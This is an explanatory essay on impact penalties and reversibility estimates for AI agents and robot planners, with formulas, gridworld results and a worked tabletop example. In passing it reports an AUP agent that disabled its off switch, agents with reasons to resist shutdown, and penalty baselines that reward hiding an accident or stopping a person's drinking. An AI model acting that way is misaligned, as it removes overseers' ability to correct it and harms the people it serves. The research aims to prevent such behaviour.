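The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. In a game called Box, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest path by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or a slightly longer path by pushing it to one side. The longer path is also strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Both paths get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

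**Relative reachability** is the loss of access to each possible state $x_1, \dots, x_m$, averaged over all $m$ of them:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it aside makes far fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is smaller.

**Attainable utility preservation**, or AUP, replaces states with auxiliary goals, which are reward functions unconnected with the task. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

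$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could collect of auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, with later rewards discounted, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The 2019 version divides the total change by the total ability after doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

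AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues had in mind an agent that someone is about to switch off. Avoiding shutdown would increase what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. But penalizing gains also discourages harmless improvements.

**The future-tasks method** gives a reward for being able to do other jobs later. If task $i$ is to reach a particular state, let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps it would take from state $s$. In a world without chance, the reward for that task is

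$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(s'_t))}$$

and the method averages this over the possible tasks. The maximum means that the agent gets no credit for preserving more than the baseline would. If a task takes 10 steps from the baseline and 4 from the current state, the agent still gets $\gamma^{10}$. If damage has raised the number to 30, it gets $\gamma^{30}$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is a loss of 0.16. Krakovna and colleagues show that, without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

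### Results in gridworlds

In the 2018 experiments, each agent trained for 10,000 rounds of a game and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. With discounting, the combinations performed as follows:

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Avoids interference (Sushi) | Avoids offsetting (Vase) | Sensitive to magnitude (Box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
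| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the first row is there only because the penalty has no effect on the agent's behavior. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty stays at its maximum. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three tests with the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and leaves the agent nothing to offset.

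These results are close to a best case. The researchers chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included safety. Someone with a real robot has no such measure. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five similar games, most of them with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five. Changing the baseline to the starting state made the agent stop a pallet that it should have left alone, and changing it to inaction brought back offsetting. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off switch. Each auxiliary reward function assigned random numbers to states, and five such functions were enough. The researchers take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different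 goals tend to increase and decrease together, so protecting the ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also protects the ability to achieve many others.

The 2020 future-tasks experiments used a more practical rule for the weight, the highest value that still let the agent do its task. In this table, the Sushi column counts acts of interference per round and the others count side effects:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
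|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the coin games, boxes stand between the agent and the coins. Picking up a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state loses that reward when it picks up its first coin, and then pushes boxes freely. The future-tasks agent goes around the boxes.

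The last row matters most for image-based planners. Exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins, so the researchers trained a two-part network. One part turns the present state into a short list of numbers, and the other does the same for a possible goal state. Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of reachability. The network cut side effects in the largest game from 3 to about 1 per round, but it made mistakes in the simple games that the exact method played perfectly.

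### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. A single careless move can make a pattern unravel over many steps, and a level has billions of possible states.

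Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli gave their agents points either for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The levels also contained green patterns that were worth no points. To score side effects, the researchers ran each level without the agent, then measured how much the green cells at the end of a real round differed from that result. Disturbing one pattern typically added 4 to the score, which the agents never saw.

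The training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the game. An encoder learned to compress each picture into a single number.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, a network learned how much of it the agent could obtain from each situation.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

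Nobody chose what the number stood for. The researchers compared the result with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

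In a separate test of different settings, the default version of AUP had just over half the side effects of PPO on the first task and earned 98% of PPO's reward, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers ran all the main comparisons on the levels used in training.

They also tried a plain penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP when the agent had to remove red cells or build among more green ones, because nothing in those tasks changed without the agent. The agent usually earned less reward with this penalty, and when new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

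The experiment is the nearest precedent for a penalty based on embeddings, because the auxiliary goal came from a learned encoding of pictures. But the agent learned its behavior over millions of steps in order to score points, whereas a goal-image planner searches for a new plan each time in order to match a photograph. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than using one, contrary to the earlier gridworld results, and encodings with more numbers tended to produce more side effects. The researchers suspect that richer auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. V-JEPA 2's encoder produces about 360,000 numbers per picture, so a penalty built on it might have the same problem.

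### A version for goal images

A brief search of papers published since January 2025 found no test of an impact penalty on a goal-image planner. Recent planners still compare a plan's predicted end state with the goal. *CARE-WM* (2026), for example, ranks plans by the distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. The method is meant to make that distance a better predictor of success, and it does not add an impact penalty.

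The parts for an impact penalty are available, though. The designer could photograph several states that the robot should keep within reach and encode them as reference embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$. A network like the one in the future-tasks experiments could estimate the reachability of each reference from any predicted embedding. The critic that Sommer and Schilling trained estimates a closely related quantity, the number of steps remaining. The cost of a plan would then be

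$$J(a_{1:T}) = D(\hat z_T, z_g) + w \max_{1 \le t \le T}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(R(\hat z'_t; e_k) - R(\hat z_t; e_k),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted embedding after $t$ steps of the plan, and $\hat z'_t$ is the predicted embedding after $t$ steps of doing nothing. The inner sum is relative reachability computed over the references instead of all possible states. The predictions for doing nothing are the same for every candidate plan, so the planner needs to calculate them only once.

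The outer maximum sets the penalty by the worst moment of the plan. If the formula used only the last predicted embedding, it would be a terminal cost again. While the glass lies on its side, the network may estimate that the full-glass state is unreachable. Once the arm has set the glass upright, the image may look as though nothing happened.

A simpler formula would compare distances to the references directly, penalizing $\big|\lVert \hat z_t - e_k\rVert - \lVert \hat z'_t - e_k\rVert\big|$. But this measures only the scene's current state, not which states the robot could still bring it to. By the triangle inequality, it never exceeds $\lVert \hat z_t - \hat z'_t\rVert$, the distance from the baseline, so it is a weaker penalty on visible change.

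The baseline requires the world model to predict a scene in which the arm stays still while people and objects keep moving. This prediction needs the effects of the world to be separated from the effects of actions. *DWM* (2026) separates them inside a world model and uses the separation to plan towards a goal image.

### Four reference states

Suppose the designer of the invented tabletop chooses four references:

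- a full glass in its place
- a full glass moved aside
- the mug at the left end of the table
- the mug at the right end

Each refers only to the object it names. There is no discounting, and the robot has no way of refilling the glass.

If the robot does nothing, all four states remain reachable. The same is true throughout plans A and B, because the robot can always carry the mug back or move the glass again. Once plan C has spilled the water, both states with a full glass are out of reach. The charge is therefore

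$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.5$$

| Plan | Terminal cost | Charge | Total, $w = 0.004$ | Total, $w = 0.05$ | Total, $w = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| A, round the glass | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B, glass pushed aside and returned | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C, glass tipped and set upright | 0.008 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.108 |

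Plan B beats plan C when $0.010 < 0.008 + 0.5w$, or $w > 0.004$. When the stack of books blocks the detour, the planner therefore chooses plan B at any weight above this threshold, and raising the weight further never makes it stop pursuing the mug goal.

If the robot can refill the glass, the penalty for plan C falls to zero because all four states are reachable again. The planner then returns to plan C because of its 0.002 advantage. The robot doesn't have to refill the glass, since the penalty depends on which states it could reach. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a refill that takes 100 steps, the reachability of a full glass is 0.37, compared with 0 when the robot can't refill it, so part of the penalty remains.

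Discounting also penalizes the task itself. Suppose plan A's only loss is that returning the mug to the left end would take 20 steps. The penalty is then $(1 - 0.99^{20})/4$, or about 0.046. Moving the mug lowers the terminal cost by 0.037, so the robot does nothing if the penalty's weight is above about 0.81.

The calculation depends heavily on the references. Adding four more mug positions, all reachable, would halve the charge for the spill to 0.25 and double the required weight to 0.008. A photograph of the mug at the left end would normally show the glass as well. If the network compared whole pictures and could detect the water, plan C would put all four references out of reach and its charge would be 1. If the network couldn't distinguish a full glass from an empty one, the charge could be zero, so a designer who wants to protect clear water should probably add food colouring to it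 before taking the photographs.

The choice of baseline matters when someone else is in the room. With the starting state as the baseline and a weight of 0.10, the robot receives a penalty of 0.05 if a person drinks the water. The planner therefore gains more by keeping the glass away from her than by moving the mug, which is its job. With either inaction baseline, the robot receives no penalty if the world model predicts that she will drink.

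### Substitution and goals that demand large changes

Suppose the robot breaks the glass and puts an identical full one in its place. If a spare glass and a tap are within reach, a network that judges by appearance will rate "a full glass in its place" as reachable throughout, so the penalty is zero with all three baselines. The penalty can protect a particular glass only if the references identify it, for example by a tag.

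With a simpler penalty on visible change, the baselines differ:

| Baseline | Penalty on visible change, added up over the job | Penalty on losing access to the tagged glass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stops once the substitute is in place | Lasts until the end of the job |
| Inaction | The same in a still room | The same, unless the glass would have broken anyway |
| Stepwise inaction | Once for the breakage and again for the substitute | Once, when the glass breaks |

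In the first column, the starting state and inaction baselines give the robot a reason to hide the accident quickly. The stepwise baseline removes that reason but also penalizes an honest replacement. The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) covers another design, which sets each step's penalty to the change in deviation since the previous step. As with the penalty that cancels itself, the total depends only on the final state, so a perfect substitute incurs no penalty.

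Some goals require a lot of change. If the goal image shows a table cleared for a party, a penalty on visible change grows with every plate the robot packs away, under any of the three baselines. A penalty weight low enough to let the robot clear the table may be too low to prevent breakages. Undiscounted relative reachability handles this well, because the robot could unpack the plates again.

Other goals require destruction. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose that breaking the eggs makes 1 of 10 reference states unreachable, and that a careless plan also smashes a bowl, which makes 2 more unreachable. Relative reachability penalizes the careful plan by $0.1w$ and the careless one by $0.3w$, so it still discourages smashing the bowl. Unreachability doesn't, because it penalizes both plans by $w$. None of the baselines removes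 the penalty for the eggs, because the eggs stay whole if the robot does nothing. A designer could delete the reference states that the goal image contradicts, such as "these eggs whole", so that the robot is penalized only for damage the goal doesn't require.

One advantage of goal images over the rewards in the gridworlds is that they penalize undoing the task for as long as the planner keeps running. The agent that put the vase back on the belt had already collected its reward for the rescue, so undoing the rescue did not reduce it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the task reward should cover every state in which the task is complete, so that undoing the task forfeits it. A goal image does this automatically. Carrying the mug back would raise the terminal cost by 0.037, so the planner would do so only if the penalty weight were high enough to have stopped it from moving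 the mug in the first place. This weakens the main argument against running the inaction baseline from the start of the job, and that baseline also gives the robot a reason to close doors behind it.

The protection covers only what the picture shows. If the owner wanted the mug moved so that she could drink her tea, the tea would still be in the mug in the baseline world, where the robot does nothing. A robot penalized for departures from that baseline could leave the mug in the right place and still have a reason to stop her from drinking the tea.

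### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, collected the main difficulties with these methods. They regard offsetting as unsolved, and give three reasons why rewarding completed states isn't enough. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm. Second, many tasks have no distinct final state. Third, an agent that keeps earning a reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. The first reason applies fully to a goal image, the second doesn't apply, and the third has little force for a planner that considers only a few seconds of arm movements.

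One proposal for tasks with a goal state is to use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The robot would not undo the consequences of reaching the goal, but could still undo its other effects. This would let the owner drink her tea, as long as someone had specified in the graph that the mug's position affects whether she drinks.

Another objection, which Krakovna and colleagues raised in 2018, is that doing nothing can be dangerous. A car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and if a crash is the baseline, even spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. In 2020 they replied that the baseline defines what would happen by default and doesn't have to be a good outcome. This settles who caused the harm, but it doesn't make the car safer. A robot arm over a table is an easier case, as long as "doing nothing" means holding still. If it means cutting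 the power while the gripper holds a glass, the baseline includes a dropped glass.

Lindner and colleagues also worry about worlds in which small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Almost any movement then counts as a large deviation, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent harm. More accurate predictions make this worse because they include more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, so that random disturbances average out.

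Comparing averages can miss damage, however. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want an agent that doesn't interfere on those occasions and doesn't break the vase on the others. Suppose a robot instead prevents all the person's accidents but breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The probability of a broken vase is unchanged, so comparing probabilities shows no impact. The alternative is to compare each outcome with what would have happened on that occasion, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

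Inaction rollouts raise another problem because an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing if the simulation assumes it will do nothing more. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's own policy instead. The cost function for goal images already comes close to this because it evaluates the whole plan, but it doesn't cover anything that happens after the plan ends.

Impact isn't always bad, either. In one of their examples, a system runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this. A designer can give some references more weight than others, for example by counting a full pill bottle ten times as much as a full glass. This is a reasonable fix for a table with a dozen objects, but it requires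 the designer to write the list that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The overall weight is also hard to set. Designers often start high and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go from doing nothing to doing harm in a single step. On the tabletop with discounting, the useful weights lie between about 0.004 and 0.81. If a designer starts at 10 and subtracts 1 each time, the robot does nothing at 1 and spills the water at 0. Halving the weight each time would find a useful value at 0.625, although no such rule can guarantee success when the useful range is narrow. In SafeLife, raising the final weight made the agent more cautious, but at still higher weights it stopped moving. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of an AUP-style penalty during use, raising it after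 each observed harm and lowering it after safe actions. This limits how often harm occurs but can't prevent the first breakage.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. A robot with a long arm could put its owner's full glass of water on top of a cupboard without penalty because it can get the glass down again, even though she can no longer reach it. Protecting her options as well would require estimating reachability for her, which takes a model of what she can do in addition to a model of the arm.

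## Costs for changes that cannot be undone

The calculation with four reference states assumed that the planner could already identify a spill as permanent. A real planner would have to learn to do this, and it can't learn it from the latent distance it already uses, because that distance is the same in both directions.

The L1 distance and the squared distance are both symmetric, meaning $D(x, y) = D(y, x)$. If the embeddings of a full glass and an empty one are 0.3 apart, emptying the glass and filling it both count as a change of 0.3. A better encoder would change this number, but it would still be the same in both directions. However, the arm can empty the glass with one careless nudge, whereas filling it requires a tap, a jug and skills that the arm may not have.

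*Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) bases a training method on the fact that wrecking a finished scene is often much easier than producing it. The robot starts in the finished scene, disturbs it at random, and uses the recording in reverse to learn how to get back. This wouldn't work for a spill, because the reversed recording would show water rising from the floor into the glass, which no movement of the arm can make happen.

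The planner therefore needs a directed measure, in which getting from $x$ to $y$ can be harder than getting from $y$ to $x$. For example, a robot may be able to empty a full glass in one step, but it can never refill the glass if there is no tap within reach.

### Learning from the order of events

Recordings contain evidence about direction, because some states regularly come before others. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function $h$ that gives every state a number, with higher numbers for states that tend to come later. One version of their method looks for the $h$ that maximises

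$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t))^2\big]$$

The first term favours a function that rises as time passes. The second, with weight $\lambda$, stops it from rising without limit.

Suppose the recordings show a glass being emptied 98 times and filled 2 times. Let $d$ be $h(\text{empty}) - h(\text{full})$. For these changes alone, the formula becomes $0.98d - 0.02d - \lambda d^2$, which is largest when $d = 0.48/\lambda$, or 0.96 if $\lambda = 0.5$. If the recordings also show the glass moving from left to right 50 times and from right to left 50 times, the same calculation gives both positions the same value of $h$.

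Rahaman and colleagues propose a per-step penalty of $\beta \max\{h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0\}$, where $\beta$ is a weight. The penalty applies only when $h$ increases, so a later decrease in $h$ does not cancel it.

The function $h$ was trained on an agent that moved at random around a small grid containing vases, which disappeared when the agent walked into them. The value of $h$ stayed level as the agent moved about, but jumped each time a vase broke. The jumps were roughly equal, so breaking many vases would be penalized much more than breaking one. In Sokoban, a warehouse game in which the agent can push boxes but not pull them, $h$ rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall, and as with the vases, nobody had to label the event as damage.

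The method is sensitive to anything else that changes steadily. When the researchers added a clock to the state, $h$ tracked the clock and rose at every step. In a kitchen, a burning candle or a patch of moving sunlight could have the same effect. Every step would then add a small penalty, which would favor plans that move past the glass quickly.

The penalty also depends on who made the recordings. If they come from somebody who repairs pottery, broken vases come before whole ones, and $h$ scores breakage as a step back in time. Rahaman and colleagues avoid this by using random movements, which are too uncoordinated to mend anything. But people who steer a robot arm usually have a purpose. In videos of tidying, the mess comes before the order, so the penalty would apply to clearing up a mess and not to making one.

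*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility by training a network to put two moments from the same recording in chronological order. The network outputs the precedence estimate $\psi(s, s')$, the probability that $s'$ comes after $s$. For an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$, $\psi(s', s)$ is the probability that the old state comes after the new one. A value near 0.5 means that the two states occur in either order, which suggests that the action is reversible. A value near 0 suggests that it isn't.

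To use this in a cost, a designer could charge $\max(0,\, 1 - 2\psi(s', s))$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if the old state never comes back. This formula and the counts below are invented for illustration:

| Change | Pairs in this order | Pairs in the opposite order | $\psi(s', s)$ | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass goes from full to empty | 98 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Glass goes from empty to full | 2 | 98 | 0.98 | 0 |
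| Glass moves from left to right | 51 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Mug moves from left to right | 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The order of the arguments is easy to get wrong. A 2025 paper on rollback swaps $s$ and $s'$ when it restates the formula, but not when it explains what the values mean. A designer who made the same mistake in the penalty term would penalize the robot for filling the glass and let it empty the glass without penalty.

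*There Is No Turning Back* acknowledges that habits can look like irreversibility, and the last row of the table shows this weakness. Anyone can carry a mug back to the left, but in these recordings people seldom did. If the charges are summed, plan C's total is still higher than plan A's, because plan C also moves the mug. But the robot's own task carries a charge of 0.90, so the robot would not move the mug at any weight above about 0.04.

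*There Is No Turning Back* uses the estimate to discourage irreversible actions while an agent explores and to reject them while it acts. One of its tests measures side effects directly in Turf, a small game where an agent can spoil the grass, and the agent spoiled none during training.

### Learning to put things back

A robot can learn what can be undone by practising undoing it, rather than by inferring it from recordings. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return everything to its starting state. The reset policy learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a)$ for each action $a$ that the forward policy proposes in state $s$. If the reward for a reset is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed after that action.

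The forward policy may take an action only if $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a) > Q_{\min}$. Otherwise the reset policy takes over before the action happens, which is called an early abort. With $Q_{\min}$ at 0.4, the arm may slide the glass aside if it has a 90% chance of restoring the scene afterwards, but it may not nudge a full glass near the table's edge if that chance is only 20%.

The experiments, all run in simulation, counted "hard resets", the times somebody would have to restore the scene by hand. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. An arm pushing a puck eventually earned the same reward as one trained in the usual way, with half as many hard resets. A runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward.

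A reset policy has an advantage over the order of events because it measures what the robot can do. A robot that has practised carrying the mug back will give that move a high value, even if people rarely make it. But the robot has to practise on things that break. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Practising inside a world model would avoid breaking real objects, but only helps if the model predicts breakage, which current models probably do badly.

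The rollback method in *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) keeps a table $\Phi(s, a)$ that estimates how often the agent returns to state $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$ there. The estimate moves towards 1 when the agent returns within $K$ steps and towards 0 when it doesn't. The method subtracts $\lambda(1 - \Phi(s, a))$ from the agent's reward. If an action turns out much worse than the agent predicted, the program also puts the agent back in its previous state.

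In CliffWalking, a standard game where an agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, the method cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, another standard game, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9% and raised the total reward by 65.7%. Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, showed that the rollback was the critical component.

The rollback is also the component that a robot can't use. In a computer game, undoing a step means assigning an old value to a variable, but a robot can't put spilled water back into a glass that way. These percentages therefore don't show how well the method would work with physical objects. The penalty based on $\Phi$ could transfer, but like precedence estimates, it is affected by the agent's habits, because it measures how often the agent goes back rather than whether it could.

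A planner with a world model can roll back actions harmlessly in simulation. If it predicts a spill, it can discard the plan before the arm moves, as long as the cost function penalizes the spill.

### Step counts in latent world models

In 2026, several groups added small networks to latent world models to estimate how many steps separate two states. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, left an existing world model unchanged and trained such a network to predict the number of steps between pairs of moments from recordings. The planner used this estimate instead of latent distance as its terminal cost.

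The test used a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway. The planner reached 97.5% of its goals with the learned step count, averaged over three versions of the world model, compared with 1.7% with latent distance. It reached 36.7% when the network was trained only on moments up to 50 steps apart, so the training pairs have to cover distances as long as those in the task.

This repair is impressive, but it doesn't supply a direction. The label is $|t_i - t_j|$, which is the same whichever moment comes first, and the researchers describe it as symmetric. A network trained this way on a video of a spill would learn that full and empty are, say, three steps apart in both directions. The network wasn't constrained to be symmetric, and swapping its two inputs changed its estimates by 6% to 8% of their average size. But averaging the two orders improved the planner's ranking of candidates,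 so the difference was probably noise.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, obtained a similar improvement in the same environment. With a learned step count, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. The network had learned something about obstacles, because its estimates were 24% higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room. Singh also averaged over both orders of each pair, so this network can't represent a one-way change.

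Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained a network whose output does depend on the order of the two states. The output $R(z, z', h)$ estimates whether the robot can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. If $z'$ comes 12 steps after $z$ in a recording, the label is "reachable" for $h = 15$ and "not reachable" for $h = 8$. Targets taken from other recordings are labeled "not reachable". They also trained the network on predicted embeddings, because it receives these during planning.

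They compared the full method with a copy of the world model that had received the same amount of extra training:

| Simulated task | Without reachability training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Two-jointed arm | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Wall with a door | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Moving a cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |

The step limit seems to matter. In a separate comparison on the wall task, a network trained to predict a directed distance without the limit as an input led to 63.6% success, compared with 74.8% for the version with the limit. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond each time the planner scores 1,024 candidates.

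These results are good evidence that a directed estimate can be learned with few resources and can help a planner, but weaker evidence that it would detect a spill. An agent that goes through a door can generally come back, so a network could do well on these tasks without learning about irreversible changes.

### Keeping the starting scene within reach

Li, Li and colleagues' planner uses the network to estimate whether the goal is within reach. A designer could also use it to estimate whether the robot can still get back to where it began. The cost of a plan would be

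$$J(a_{1:T}) = D(\hat z_T, z_g) + w \max_{1 \le t \le T} \big[1 - R(\hat z_t, z_0, h)\big]$$

where $z_0$ is the embedding of the scene before the job started. As with the earlier penalties, the planner keeps this reference fixed throughout the job and charges for the worst moment of the plan.

For the tabletop, suppose that the network has learned its job well and gives these estimates:

| Plan | Lowest estimated chance of getting back | Charge | Total, $w = 0.02$ | Total, $w = 0.10$ | Total, $w = 0.60$ |
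|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| A, round the glass | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| B, glass pushed aside and returned | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| C, glass tipped and set upright | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.578 |

Plan B ranks ahead of plan C at any weight above about 0.002, whereas a penalty on distance moved ranked plan C ahead. If the stack of books blocks the detour, the robot uses plan B for weights up to about 0.46. Above that, its slight uncertainty about whether it could restore the scene stops it from moving the mug.

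The step limit $h$ needs as much thought as the weight. If carrying the mug back takes 18 steps and $h$ is 10, the network should rate the starting scene as out of reach in all three plans. Each plan then has a charge of about 1, and plan C again has the lowest total. Depending on the weight, the robot either spills the water or does nothing. If $h$ is 200 and the robot can refill a glass in 100 steps, the spill adds no charge. A sensible limit is a little longer than the time needed to undo the task itself.

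This cost is a learned version of unreachability with the starting state as the baseline. It therefore does not count any damage after the first irreversible change, and it penalizes the robot for what other people do.

The training data pose a more basic problem. In Li, Li and colleagues' method, pairs from the same recording always run forwards in time, so a recording of a spill contains the pair "full, then empty" but no example labelled to show that full can't be reached from empty. Pairs from different recordings don't help, because they all count as unreachable, whether the change is a spill or a mug moving to the left. The reverse estimate would therefore be largely guesswork.

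Adding every pair in reverse with the label "not reachable" would make things worse, because most recordings of somebody moving a mug end with the mug in its new place, and the network would learn that mugs can't go back. The designer needs recordings in which people or robots undo whatever they can, and that are long enough to show this. V-JEPA 2-AC's training clips last four seconds, which is hardly enough to carry a mug across a table and back. Alternating between a task and a reset, as in *Leave no Trace*, would produce more suitable data.

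Predicted embeddings are another source of error. When Singh applied the step-count network to the original developers' world model, the network's error rose from 10.4 steps on real images to 18.0 on imagined ones. Training the network on imagined embeddings as well brought the two errors close together, but the planner still reached only 34% of its goals, compared with 70% for a simple cost based on the agent's estimated position. The reverse cost would depend on predictions of accidents, which are likely to be among the least accurate.

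Apparently no one has published a test of whether this cost prevents side effects in a goal-image planner. The closest evidence comes from the small games with the vases and the grass, where the agent had no goal image. The three groups that added step counts or reachability to latent world models measured how often the planner reached its goal, but did not report what else it disturbed. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026) is a benchmark with reversibility as one of its axes, but it is for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings.

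### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Even a perfect estimate of reversibility wouldn't measure harm exactly, because some irreversible changes are harmless. Tearing open a sugar sachet and stirring the sugar into somebody's tea are both irreversible, but the person who asked for the tea won't mind. Exempting changes that the goal image shows, as with the eggs in an omelette, wouldn't help much here, because a photograph doesn't show dissolved sugar and the torn sachet may already be in the bin.

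Other harms are easy to reverse. A robot that parks a trolley in front of a fire exit can move it at any time, so the reverse cost is close to zero for as long as the exit stays blocked. The reverse cost is also close to zero when a robot waves a knife near someone's hand and then puts it down, because the scene returns to what it was if nothing goes wrong. These cases call for a rule about what the robot may do while it works towards the goal.

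Whether a change is reversible also depends on who has to reverse it. The robot can't retrieve a block it has pushed out of its reach, but a person can put it back in a few seconds. If the robot sweeps a jigsaw puzzle off a table, a person may need a whole evening to put it back together. Eysenbach and colleagues treat all manual resets as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of the workspace. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this.

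The effect of such costs can be large. If an action has a 20% chance of putting a block out of reach and a person needs 0.1 minutes to fetch it, the expected cost is 0.02 minutes. If an action has a 1% chance of breaking a wine glass and a person needs 30 minutes to sweep up and buy another, the expected cost is 0.3 minutes. The robot should therefore give the risk to the glass 15 times as much weight as the risk to the block. If all resets had equal costs, it would give the risk to the block 20 times as much weight as the risk to the glass.

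A robot can also ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to check whether the current state is irreversible, as part of a method for deciding when a person should step in. This keeps a learning robot from wasting time in a state it can't recover from, but it doesn't reduce the person's work. A robot that can always call for help may also have less incentive to avoid such states.

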